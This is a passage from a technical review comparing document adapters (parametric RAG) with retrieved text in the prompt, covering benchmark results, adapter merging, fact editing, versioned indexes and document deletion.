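Adapters may help partly by giving the model practice in answering questions. To check this, Tang and colleagues trained one general adapter on 400 examples drawn from the training material of many passages. With that adapter and no documents, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, close to the 30.7% it reached with the adapters for the correct passages. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher with the general adapter (24.7%) than with the passage adapters (18.3%). On HotpotQA, the general adapter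 did not improve the larger model's score, so the passage adapters must have supplied some facts there. Tang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to document knowledge, which fits the HotpotQA results better than the 2WikiMultihopQA results.

### News from after the training cutoff

Models are usually trained on Wikipedia and can answer many questions about it without help. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with Llama-3-8B in *FCPRAG*. On PopQA, the model's F1 (on a scale of 100) was 36.4 with no document, 38.0 with text and 39.1 with adapters. Su and colleagues had reported 16.1 for text with the same model and question set. The two text baselines differ by 22 points, so the adapters' one-point lead over text is hard to interpret.

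In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the question is which of two early films came out first. One film's title mentions a church youth brigade, and the search returned three passages about the history of such brigades. The model still named the right film, most likely from its original weights or by guessing.

To rule out such answers, Tang and colleagues collected 300 news articles from 2025, published after the training cutoff of all their models. A larger model wrote 600 questions about them, half about single facts and half requiring several facts from the same article. The researchers split the articles into 807 passages, trained an adapter for each, and supplied the correct passages as adapters or as text. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

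| Model | No document | Adapters | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8.5 | 13.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 7.2 | 9.2 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 15.8 | 20.3 | 69.8 |

For the largest model, putting the text in the prompt added 54 points, while adapters added 4.5. The adapters did store some new facts, such as Braxton's broken nose. But on questions that required several facts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.7% with text, 19.0% with adapters and 18.0% without any document. On these articles, the models used text in the prompt far better than knowledge in adapters, although Su and colleagues had argued that a model may never use text in its prompt as well as knowledge in its weights.

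The adapters that Dynamic Parametric RAG generated did even worse. With them, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 9.2% and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored 6.0%, and neither score was significantly different from the model's score with no document. Tang and colleagues found that the hypernetwork that generates these adapters produced nearly identical weights for unrelated articles. Newer hypernetworks do better, but Charakorn and colleagues treat the score with the text in the prompt as the upper bound for theirs.

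### Longer documents and more training

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues got much better results from adapters, although they chose harder documents. Their collections include earnings reports of about 1,000 tokens and fictional patient records of nearly 12,000. They gave Qwen3-8B the right document in one of several forms, including a rank-64 LoRA adapter and two cached representations, Cartridges and Compaction. They trained a Cartridge for each document, while Compaction compresses the document's keys and values without training. Both took up half the space of the full keys and values.

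| Task | No document | Text | Cartridges | Compaction | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (patient records) | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 75.3 |
| QuALITY (stories and essays) | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 73.7 |
| QASPER (research papers) | 19.2 | 56.7 | 54.9 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| FinQA (earnings reports) | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 66.4 | 49.0 |
| TechQA (IBM support notes) | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
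| Average | 24.9 | 73.6 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 64.5 |

LongHealth and QuALITY are multiple-choice tests, on which guessing alone gives 20% and 25%. QASPER uses F1, and the other tasks count correct answers.

LoRA closed about 81% of the gap between no document and text, compared with 8% in the news test. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **Training data.** Tang and colleagues followed the original recipe of three short training sequences per passage, each used once. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues generated 40,000 examples per collection, which comes to about 80 for each support note and 2,000 for each patient record.
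- **Rank.** A rank of 64 gives an adapter 32 times as many numbers per matrix as a rank of 2. LoRA's scores rose with adapter size up to a point and then levelled off.
- **Objective.** Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues trained their adapters by distillation. When they switched to ordinary next-token training and kept everything else the same, the average fell from 64.6 to 60.9. The objective therefore accounts for only a small part of the difference.
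- **Document length.** A long document contains more facts for one adapter to hold, so length should have lowered these scores.

The experiments differ in both training data and rank, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Charakorn and colleagues' distillation results improved considerably when each passage had 100 practice questions instead of 20, which suggests that the amount of data matters a great deal.

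LoRA came close to text on the support notes but fell almost 18 points short of it on the earnings reports. To answer a FinQA question, the model has to build a formula from figures in the report and get a result within 1% of the correct value, so the adapter has to store those figures precisely.

The ranking also depends on the model. With Gemma-3-12B, text averaged 68.9, Compaction 65.2 and LoRA 50.8. LoRA was twice as far behind text as it was with Qwen3-8B. Cartridges fell to 37.3, which Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute to damage to the model's general abilities.

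Gemma-3-12B is also the largest model in any of these comparisons between document adapters and text. Su and colleagues' impression that larger models benefit more came from two Llama models. The news test doesn't support it, since adapters added 5.0 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 2.0 for the 1.5-billion model and 4.5 for the 7-billion model. Much larger models might store documents better, but they might also read them better, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap between adapters and text would grow or shrink.

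### Merging adapters

In a customer-service system, the passage that answers a question isn't known in advance, so the system retrieves several. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated four of their tasks with a search component that returned the best 1, 3, 5 or 10 chunks of text. They then loaded the adapters for the documents containing those chunks and averaged the adapters' weights. The final column below gives the score of one adapter trained jointly on the whole collection.

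| Task | No document | Adapters for 1 chunk | Adapters for 3 chunks | Joint adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 2.9 | 34.5 | 4.9 | 13.0 |
| TechQA | 21.1 | 57.4 | 23.5 | 40.0 |

Scores with one chunk are lower than with the right document because the top result sometimes came from another document. Three chunks were more likely to include the right document, but the model answered hardly better than with no document.

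The score on QuALITY fell more slowly, from 70.8 with one chunk to 44.2 with ten, compared with 43.6 without a document. QuALITY's documents are long, and three chunks came from only 1.4 different documents on average, so there was less to merge. On FinQA and TechQA, three chunks nearly always came from three different documents.

The collapse is consistent with the weakness described earlier, that every loaded adapter contributes to every token. Suppose a customer asks about returns, and the search finds handbook passages on returns, shipping costs and gift cards. Averaging the three adapters cuts the returns correction to a third of its trained strength and adds two corrections trained for questions about shipping and gift cards. Adding the adapters without dividing by three would restore the returns correction but triple the interference from the other two.

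Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tried three other ways of merging. One places the adapters' matrices side by side. TIES drops the smaller entries of each adapter and resolves conflicts between positive and negative values before averaging. DARE randomly drops entries and scales up the rest. With five retrieved documents, all four methods scored between 5.0 and 5.1 on FinQA and within about a point of one another on the other tasks. The researchers conclude that combining separately trained adapters causes the problem, whichever formula is used.

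Larger adapters didn't help either. With ten chunks, the largest adapters and ones 25 times smaller all scored around 5 on FinQA and between 40 and 49 on LongHealth. A higher rank gives an adapter more room for its own document, but doesn't stop it from interfering with answers about other documents.

Results with cached representations show that training can prevent accuracy from falling as chunks are added. Compaction prepares each document separately, and its score on TechQA fell from 65.4 with one chunk to 26.4 with ten. Cartridges trained with a method that mixes documents scored 70.7 with one chunk and 70.9 with ten. On LongHealth, their score rose from 70.8 to 83.2 because adding chunks made it more likely that the right document was present.

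The joint adapter recovers some of the accuracy lost in merging because it is trained on all the documents together. But on FinQA and TechQA, loading only the adapter for the top search result works better, scoring 34.5 and 57.4. The drawback is that a single document's adapter lacks some of the facts needed for a question that draws on two documents. A joint adapter also has no separate file for each document, which makes it harder to update or delete one.

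Su and colleagues merged three adapters for every question and saw no such collapse, probably because their adapters held little about any particular passage. If much of the benefit comes from practice in giving short answers, all the adapters share that benefit, and merging preserves it. Another result from Tang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. When they replaced all three retrieved passages with random ones, the model with the resulting adapters still did no worse than the model with no documents.

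### Attempts to repair merging

Zhu and colleagues kept the separately trained adapters and changed how much each one counts. Their system, FCPRAG, adds a small network that compares the question with each retrieved passage and gives the passage a score $s_i$. It also outputs two settings for the question as a whole, a temperature τ and a gate g between 0 and 1. With N passages, the weight of adapter i is

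$$w_i = g\,\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}} + (1-g)\,\frac{1}{N}$$

A low τ puts most of the weight on the passages with the highest scores. A low g makes the weights more equal, which is safer when the scores are unreliable. The system then multiplies the weights by N, so that they average 1, and adds up the weighted adapters.

To train this network, Zhu and colleagues merged all the adapters for a practice question and measured the F1 score, then removed one adapter at a time and measured it again. The drop in F1 measures how much the removed adapter contributed to the merge. They couldn't test each adapter by itself because the ranking of adapters used alone had almost no correlation with their ranking within a merge (0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1), although the same adapter came first in both rankings in 67% of cases.

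On 2WikiMultihopQA, the learned weights raised Llama-3-8B's F1 from 37.1 to 41.4, compared with 35.5 for retrieved text. An untrained version of the network left the score at 37.1, so the improvement came from what the network had learned. The advantage over text disappeared when Zhu and colleagues retrieved more passages for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Method | 3 passages | 4 passages | 5 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
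| Text in the prompt | 26.0 | 28.6 | 28.8 |
| Adapters with equal weights | 28.1 | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Adapters with learned weights | 29.9 | 27.0 | 28.2 |

These tests use F1 and the same four question sets as the original experiments, so both earlier objections apply to them. Weighting the adapters better can suppress the ones for shipping and gift cards, but it doesn't help two separately trained adapters work together when a question needs both.

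*Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) changes the training instead. Ordinary document adapters each learn two things, the facts in a document and how to answer questions, so adding three of them applies the second lesson three times. In the new design, the researchers first train one task adapter on examples that don't depend on any single document. They then freeze it and train a knowledge adapter for each document on top of it. When a question arrives, the system loads

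$$\Delta\theta = \Delta\theta_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\Delta\theta_{\text{knowledge},\,i}$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are either equal or taken from the search scores. The researchers present this as a way to make adapters easier to combine and do not assume that it separates facts from skills completely. The design removes the repeated task training, but the knowledge adapters still learn separately and can still interfere with one another.

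### Putting a whole collection into the weights

Training on all the documents at once avoids merging, and in one comparison it beat retrieval, though only when the training data were questions and answers. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, wrote more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events of 2024, which were too recent for their models to know. They trained rank-16 LoRA matrices on the whole collection. Llama-2-7B answered 27.8% of the four-option questions correctly without help and 67.2% with retrieved text. Its score was 32.9% after training on the raw articles and 83.2% after training on questions and answers.

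The last figure probably overstates how much the model learned about the events. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 the test questions, both from the same short passages, so many of the tested facts may have come up in training. The trained model also had an extra output layer for choosing among the options and had practised on thousands of questions in that format, while the model with retrieved text had seen three examples. Yang and colleagues note that such training can mix up knowledge with learned patterns in the task. A fairer test would give the retrieval system the same practice and require both models to write out their answers, as a customer-service assistant must.

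Training on documents can also damage abilities the model already had. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues tested their adapted models on school mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. LoRA adapters for single documents did no measurable harm at any rank, but full fine-tuning and large adapters without the low-rank restriction did. The largest of these lowered the mathematics score from about 92 to 60. Cartridges lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 6% on average, and with Gemma-3-12B they cut the mathematics score from 88.7 to 36.1. The researchers think the low rank protects the model, because LoRA did better than other adapters with the same number of weights. They tested only one document's adapter at a time, so the result doesn't cover merged adapters.

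The damage was much greater in *Inject, Align, Recover* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on an entire collection. Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 65.8% to 8.8% after training on questions and answers about the documents. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form as well as forgetting facts.

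Kou and colleagues reduced the damage with three stages of training. The model first learns to reconstruct the documents from summaries, outlines or opening passages, then practises answering questions about them. In the last stage, the researchers merge the trained weights $\theta_{\text{trained}}$ with the original weights $\theta_0$. The simplest version is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_0)$$

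with λ between 0 and 1, so that the model keeps only part of each change. They also tried more selective methods, including TIES, which they used for their largest model, Qwen3-32B:

| Qwen3-32B | Questions about the collection | Instruction following | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.2 | 87.5 | 74.8 |
| Trained on questions and answers only | 56.4 | 58.5 | 44.0 |
| After the first two stages | 63.9 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
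| After merging with the original weights | 62.8 | 67.0 | 74.5 |

Merging restored almost all of the general knowledge and lowered the score on the collection by about one point, but instruction following stayed 20 points below its original level. In tests on smaller models, LoRA often preserved general abilities better than the three-stage method but usually learned less about the documents. The 62.8% shows that a 32-billion-parameter model can learn part of a collection. Kou and colleagues did not test the models with retrieved text, so their results don't show how well that model would have done with the relevant passages in its prompt.

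## What does it take to add or correct a fact?

To correct a fact in a text corpus, someone edits the sentence and software updates its search entry. With a document adapter, the operator must also rebuild the adapter. If many documents share one set of weights, no separate part holds the old fact, so they all need further training. After any of these updates, the model may still give the old answer because the search finds an outdated passage or because the original weights favour the old fact too strongly.

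### Editing the text

Suppose the company changes "30 days" to "60 days" in its handbook. With retrieval grounding, the update takes four steps:

1. Software splits the new handbook into passages and finds the ones that changed.
2. The encoder computes a new vector for each changed passage.
3. The index takes in the new vectors and drops the old ones, or marks them as superseded.
4. If the system keeps finished answers to common questions, the operator clears them.

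*LiveVectorLake* (Prajapati, 2026) describes a system that finds changed passages by hashing. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and replacing "30" with "60" produces a completely different code. The system compares each paragraph's code with the stored ones and sends only new or altered paragraphs to the encoder. Superseded paragraphs leave the search index but stay in cheaper storage, with the dates when they applied. In a test with 100 synthetic documents in five versions, an update reprocessed 10–15% of the content, compared with 85–95% for a common setup that re-encodes every updated document in full. The new text was searchable in under two seconds. This was a small proof of concept, and the savings depend on how much of each document an update changes.

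Hashing only finds paragraphs that someone has edited. If a separate FAQ page also says "30 days", its hash stays the same and the outdated page stays in the index. Xu (2026), in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposes linking related passages, so that a change to one lowers the confidence scores of the others and flags them for review. The software has to identify related passages before the change, which it does mainly by comparing their texts.

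Lewis and colleagues tested a much larger update in 2020. They listed 82 world leaders' positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" They did this once with an index of Wikipedia from 2016 and once with the index from 2018:

| Index | Correct for the leaders of 2016 | Correct for the leaders of 2018 |
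|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model's weights were the same in both runs, so replacing the index was enough to update most of the answers that the system could get right at all. But this was an easier case than the handbook because Lewis and colleagues replaced every page at once, leaving no 2016 page in the index to compete with its newer version.

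### Making the adapter again

Parametric RAG still uses a search index, so the operator has to carry out the steps above and then produce everything that depends on the changed passage. The table shows what has to change in each design when one passage changes:

| Item | Text only | Trained adapter | Adapter generated on demand | Weights shared by all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
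| Search entry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the design uses search |
| Rewrite and practice questions | No | Yes | No | In most designs |
| Training run | No | For one passage | No | For some or all of the collection |
| Weights | None | One adapter | One adapter, at the next question | The shared weights |
| Record linking passage and adapter | No | Yes | No | None exists |

To update a trained adapter, the operator repeats Su and colleagues' entire procedure on the changed passage. The operator must also remove the old adapter from storage and from the memory of any server that has loaded it.

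Retraining the adapter for one passage takes only about 15 seconds. But if the software cuts documents every 100 words, adding a sentence near the top of the handbook shifts all the later boundaries, and all 50 adapters would need retraining. Cutting at paragraph breaks avoids this.

Checking the result is harder. Anyone can see that the edited sentence says 60 days, but to check the adapter, someone has to question the model in various wordings and read its answers. Tang and colleagues rate Parametric RAG as hard to update, which describes the difficulty of checking an adapter better than the time needed to train it. Adding a new document is simpler than correcting an old one, since the operator makes one more adapter and leaves the rest alone.

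### Weights that many documents share

In RING, or with one adapter trained on a whole collection, the operator has no file for the returns passage. The operator can retrain from the base model on the corrected collection, which keeps "30 days" out of the training data but repeats all the work. Continuing to train on the new passage takes less work, but the earlier training on "30 days" has already changed the weights.

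*From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train new documents into a model that already holds other facts. The paper found that after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, the model recalled a fact in the format used in training but failed when a question used other words or combined several facts.

Their method, GRIN, starts with the same fine-tuning and then adds reinforcement learning on more varied questions. Reinforcement learning usually has the model write several answers to a question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. When a fact is new, every answer may be wrong. All the scores are then zero, so no answer is above average and the model learns nothing. GRIN therefore adds the correct answer to the group. If seven wrong answers score 0 and the added one scores 1, the average is 1/8. The correct answer scores 7/8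 above the average, so training raises its probability. Once the model's own answers are all correct, they score the same as the added one, and training no longer raises its probability.

Hou and colleagues report that GRIN did much better than fine-tuning at answering questions that combine facts or require inference, and at replacing old facts with new ones. The two were about equal on simple recall. To test replacement, the researchers had the model draft encyclopedia pages from its own knowledge, had another model change the names, dates and numbers, and used the revised pages as the training documents. They then asked each question several times and counted a failure if the old fact appeared in any of the answers.

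### Editing a single fact

Developers can also change one fact in the weights without training on a document. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It treats a feed-forward matrix W as a lookup table. A vector k that represents the subject, such as the shop's return policy, goes in, and a vector that carries the stored fact comes out. ROME finds an output v* that makes the model give the new answer, and then changes the matrix:

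$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{*}-Wk)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. The vector u determines which other inputs the edit affects, and ROME computes u so that their outputs change as little as possible. The correction has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter, but it applies to a single matrix in one layer.

According to *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026), editing methods of this kind treat facts as isolated pairs, which leads to errors in related facts, known as ripple effects. After an edit, a model might say the return period is 60 days and still tell a customer it is too late to return shoes bought 45 days ago. With the passage in its prompt, the model can work out the answer from the new rule.

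Cheng and colleagues compared ROME with adapters from Doc-to-LoRA, which they strengthened as described below. On 40 questions about changed facts, ROME got 72.5% right and the adapters 77.5%. That is a difference of two questions, and the ROME software crashed on two that the researchers counted as wrong, so the result doesn't show that either method is more accurate. ROME was much slower, taking 45 to 60 seconds per edit, while the adapter took about half a second. ROME also needs each fact as a subject, a relation and a new value, so someone would have to break a revised handbook into such facts first.

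### Old and new versions in one index

A company may have good reason to keep the old handbook searchable, for example if purchases made before the change still have a 30-day limit. The search then has to distinguish between two nearly identical passages. The question "How long do I have to send back these shoes?" contains neither "30" nor "60", so BM25 scores both passages about the same. Comparing vectors doesn't help much either. Xu uses the same example, a policy that goes from 30 to 60 days, and notes that both versions are almost equally similar to the question.

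In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) measured how often this leads to wrong answers. They wrote 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation, many of them successive versions of the same document. Ordinary RAG answered 58% correctly, and their version-aware system answered 90%. On the 20 questions about the content of a particular version, ordinary RAG scored 55% and their system scored 100%.

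Their system labels every passage with its document and version, and stores the order of the versions. For each question, a language model identifies the relevant document and version, and the system searches only passages with those labels. A revised edition of the study tested four language models on 869 questions about software. Ordinary RAG scored between 34% and 58%, and the version-aware system between 84% and 94%. On legislation, where an amendment may alter a few words in a very long text, the ranges were 21–26% and 68–75%.

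A simple system can achieve most of this gain. With GPT-5.4 mini, one of the models, ordinary RAG scored 40.5%. Adding only the labels and a filter raised the score to 85.5%, and the full system reached 94.4%.

The rest of the gain comes mainly from questions about changes, such as "When did the return period go up to 60 days?" Neither version of the handbook alone contains the answer, because a passage from the new version shows the 60-day rule but not that it was missing earlier. Huwiler and colleagues therefore compare consecutive versions when they build the index and store the differences as text. Without these stored differences, accuracy on changes that no changelog mentioned fell by 28 points on average, and about 88% of the wrong answers to questions about changes were confident.

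The filter needs a version name, though, and a customer is more likely to say "I bought them in March." Xu instead adds a freshness score to the search, which helped cut outdated answers from 35.0% to 13.3% on a small set of synthetic policies. But the score halves every 30 days by default, so a rule that has been correct for years would be at a disadvantage to any newer passage on the same subject.

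Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine models on 3,050 questions about dates, based on 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. An amendment to a customs rule states what it replaces and when it takes effect, and the earlier rule remains the right answer for the earlier period. The best average score was 35.4% with no documents, 58.1% with an ordinary vector search and 68.5% with the right documents in the prompt.

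When a question involved several amendments, the search caused much of the trouble. GPT-5.2 put amendments in the right order in 66.2% of cases when it had all the documents, but in only 31.4% when it relied on the search, which often missed one of the documents. The search ignored dates, so a better one should narrow this gap. Even with the right documents, the models often picked the wrong version or gave it the wrong date.

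### Answers that change when a corpus grows

Adding documents can change answers to questions that nobody meant to affect. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning and Li, 2026) measured this by giving the same system access first to one of the seven parts of an index of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and then to all seven. The system used DeepSeek V4 Flash to answer 400 questions from Natural Questions, with the eight best documents for each.

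Language models often answer the same question differently when nothing has changed, so simply comparing answers before and after an update would exaggerate its effect. If a system answers "30 days" half the time and "60 days" half the time, whatever documents it has, its answers before and after an update will differ in half of all cases even though the update had no effect.

Ning and Li therefore had the system answer every question twice with each corpus. A language model judged whether two answers stated the same fact, without knowing which corpus they came from. The measure is

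$$\text{excess change} = \text{disagreement between corpora} - \text{disagreement within the same corpus}$$

For the system that answers at random, both terms are 50%, and the excess change is zero. For a system that always says "30 days" before an update and "60 days" after it, the terms are 100% and 0%. In the experiment they were 21.125% and 10.875%, so the excess was 10.25 percentage points and about half of the apparent change was ordinary variation.

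Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, even though many answers changed. Of 800 before-and-after comparisons, 46 went from an answer that matched the reference to one that didn't, and 34 went the other way, so the gains offset most of the losses. Another 155 went from one non-matching answer to a different one, which doesn't affect accuracy. On 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one answer both times before the expansion and a different answer both times after it. For example, it said Darth Vader's Star Destroyer was *Devastator* both times with the small corpus and *Executor* both times with the large one.

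The excess was smaller on TriviaQA, another set of general-knowledge questions, at 2.1 points, and accuracy rose by 1.25 points. With a different DeepSeek model and 100 of the original questions, the excess was 8.75 points and accuracy rose by 3 points.

These results show that a stable accuracy score is weak evidence that an update left other answers unchanged. They don't predict what a handbook correction would do, because the corpus grew to seven times its size without any corrections, and on average only 1.2 of the eight documents retrieved for a question stayed the same. To check an update, an operator can ask a fixed set of questions twice before it and twice after it, then read the answers that changed consistently. This method uses only the answers, so it would also work for a retrained adapter.

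### Why the old answer can win

Even if the operator loads the right adapter, the model may still output "30 days". Cheng and colleagues explain this with logits, the scores that a model assigns to possible answers. The higher an answer's logit, the more probable the answer.

Let ℓ(y) be the base model's score for an answer y, and suppose each answer is a single token. The old answer's lead in the base model is

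$$\Delta_{\text{base}}=\ell(y_{\text{old}})-\ell(y_{\text{new}})$$

Loading the adapter changes the score of each answer by some amount δ(y). The adapter's push towards the new answer is

$$\Delta_{\text{adapter}}=\delta(y_{\text{new}})-\delta(y_{\text{old}})$$

The new answer wins if its total score is higher:

$$\ell(y_{\text{new}})+\delta(y_{\text{new}})>\ell(y_{\text{old}})+\delta(y_{\text{old}})$$

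Moving the ℓ terms to one side and the δ terms to the other gives

$$\Delta_{\text{adapter}}>\Delta_{\text{base}}$$

Here is the handbook case with invented numbers:

| | Score of "30" | Score of "60" | Lead of "30" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Change from the adapter | −0.5 | +1.5 | −2 |
| Model with the adapter | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Model with the adapter's effect doubled | 8 | 9 | −1 |

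The adapter shifts the model toward "60" by 2, but the base model favors "30" by 3, so the model still answers "30". The same adapter would have been enough if the lead had been 1. Doubling the adapter's effect to 4 makes "60" the more likely answer.

If "60" and "30" are the only two possible answers, a lead of 1 gives "60" a probability of only 73%. A system that picks its words at random according to their probabilities would still give about one in four customers the old answer, "30 days". Over five attempts, the probability of getting the old answer at least once is 79%, which is why Hou and colleagues ask each question several times.

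The condition has to predict the outcome, because both of its sides come from the same scores that decide the outcome. Cheng and colleagues measured both sides for 194 questions and found that the condition predicted the outcome every time. They call this strong support for their theory, but the algebra guarantees it. The claim that adapters don't push harder when the old fact is stronger does need evidence. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork was trained on documents without regard to whether they contradicted the base model, so nothing in its training rewarded a larger push where one was necessary. Cheng and colleagues first describe the push as roughly constant, but their measurements show that it varies widely, and they settle for the weaker claim that it doesn't depend on the base model's lead.

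The accuracy results support that weaker claim. The 194 questions go with documents that contradict well-known facts, for example by saying that the capital of the United Kingdom has moved to Birmingham. Cheng and colleagues sorted the questions by the probability that a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters gave to the true fact. With the adapter loaded, the model gave the document's answer to 68% of the questions in the quarter with the lowest probabilities and 16% in the quarter with the highest. With Mistral-7B, the share was between 55% and 59% in three groups and 19% in the group where the true facts were most probable, but that group had only 16 questions, so the evidence from this model is thin.

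### Making the adapter stronger

If the adapter's effect is too small, an operator can multiply its matrices by a number greater than 1. Cheng and colleagues multiplied one of the two matrices by 1.75 in the quarter of the layers where the adapter was largest. This raised the Gemma model's accuracy from 46.4% to 60.9% on the 69 questions about the best-known facts, such as the chemical formula of water.

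They improved the results by first putting the question to the base model. If it answered that it didn't know, they left the adapter unchanged. Otherwise they multiplied the matrix by 2 in a third of the layers. This raised accuracy on the same questions to 71.0%, and with Mistral-7B from 53.6% to 72.5%. Recall of entirely new facts stayed at about 97% with the Gemma model. For the most strongly held quarter of the facts, accuracy rose from 16% to 47%, so the model still gave the old answer more than half the time.

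A stronger adapter can also do more damage when a question is unrelated to its document. With unrelated documents loaded, the Gemma model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 31.5% to 20.2%. The score returned to 31.2% when the system used the adapter only if the question and the document shared at least one content word. Multiplying the adapter by 3 in every layer cut the F1 score on SQuAD from 70.0 to 47.5, while doing so in only a quarter of the layers cut it to 64.2.

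A handbook revision often changes several rules at once, and the method works less well in that case. When Cheng and colleagues put three contradictory documents into one adapter, the strengthened version conveyed 8 of the 18 new facts, compared with 3 without strengthening.

Tang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that adapters make models more faithful to a document that conflicts with the knowledge in their weights. They tested three models on 900 questions about passages in which names and other details had been changed. The models gave the passage's answer most often with both an adapter and the text in the prompt, less often with the text alone, less often still with the adapter alone, and least often with neither.

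Tang and colleagues report an improvement from adding adapters to text, while Cheng and colleagues used adapters alone, so the two results are compatible. Suppose the model favors the old answer by 3 points, and the text and the adapter each shift it 2 points toward the new one. Neither would change the answer alone, but together they would if their effects add up, because the total shift would be 4 points. Tang and colleagues didn't measure these quantities or sort the questions by how strongly the model held the old fact, so this is only a plausible explanation. Their average could also hide failures on the most strongly held facts.

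### When the model doesn't follow the text

A model can also answer from its weights instead of the text in its prompt. When Cheng and colleagues put the document in the Gemma model's prompt, the model gave the document's answer to only 63.8% of the questions about the best-known facts, more than with the original adapter but less than with the strengthened one. Mistral-7B followed the text far more often, on 98.3% of a set of 60 conflict questions.

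Telling the Gemma model in the prompt to trust the document over what it had learned in training nearly eliminated the problem. Accuracy reached 99.2% on the 130 questions about moderately and very well-known facts, compared with 76.9% for the strengthened adapter. Cheng and colleagues object that someone has to know about a conflict to write such an instruction, but a company can put "Answer from the handbook" into every prompt without knowing where the handbook and the model disagree. Their stronger objection is that anyone who can alter the prompt can remove or contradict the instruction.

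A false statement elsewhere in the prompt can also keep the model from using the right text. For example, a customer might write, "I know I only have 30 days, so is it too late for shoes I bought six weeks ago?" Sobhani and colleagues tested such cases with 116 of their customs questions. Each prompt contained the retrieved official clauses, followed by an introduction that misstated a rule. No model answered more than 25.1% of the questions correctly. When the full official documents replaced the search results, the best score was 27.6%.

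Sobhani and colleagues describe this as models following their own confident answers instead of the official text. But the false statement was in the prompt, so the test mainly measures how models handle a conflict between two parts of the prompt. Some errors also come from the difficulty of the questions and from the scoring, which gives little or no credit to an answer with a wrong date. The researchers don't give scores for the same 116 questions without the misleading introduction, so the size of its effect is unknown.

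## What does it take to delete a document?

With retrieval grounding, an operator deletes a document by removing its text, its search entry and every copy of them. If the document has its own adapter, the operator deletes that file too. Deletion is much harder when many documents share weights, because the only sure method is to retrain the model without the document. Other methods use less compute by training the model to stop giving answers that draw on the document, but testers have often recovered the knowledge.

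Suppose the handbook also contains the sentence "Maria Keller handles disputed returns." She leaves the company and asks it to erase her name.

### Exact deletion and unlearning

Deletion is exact if the system ends up as it would have been if nobody had ever supplied the document. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, define this by the procedure $\mathcal{A}$ that builds a model from a collection D. After the exact deletion of a document d, the operator must have the model

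$$\mathcal{A}(D\setminus\{d\})$$

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it further. One simple method alternates between two steps, where L is the training loss and η the size of a step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{deleted}}(\theta),\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{retained}}(\theta)$$

The first step makes the model less likely to produce the deleted text, such as "Keller" after "Disputed returns go to Maria". The second is ordinary training on the other documents, to limit the damage.

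*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removing a document's influence on the weights from suppressing it in the answers, and warns that confusing the two misleads people about legal compliance. Researchers disagree about the terms. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "unlearning" for results close to retraining without the data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call such results "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing the whole kind of material that the examples came from. The difference matters to Keller because a model retrained without the handbook may still learn her name from another document, such as a staff list.

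### Deleting an adapter

In Parametric RAG, each adapter depends only on the base model and its own passage. If the operator deletes one of the handbook's 50 adapters, the base model and the other 49 are the same as if that passage had never existed. The operator doesn't have to question the model to establish this. But it covers only the adapter's own contribution, and the passage can leave traces elsewhere:

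| Place | What can remain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and backups | Copies of the adapter | Delete every copy |
| Merged weights | The adapter's share of a sum or average | Subtract it |
| Adapters shared by many documents, as in Poly-PRAG | Facts in the shared matrices | Retrain them without the passage |
| Hypernetwork | Whatever it learned, if the passage was in its training data | Retrain the hypernetwork |
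| Generated training data | Rewrites and questions that repeat the name | Delete them |
| Search index | The text and vector used to find the adapter | Delete them as in a text corpus |
| Base model | Anything it learned in its original training | Retrain or replace the base model |

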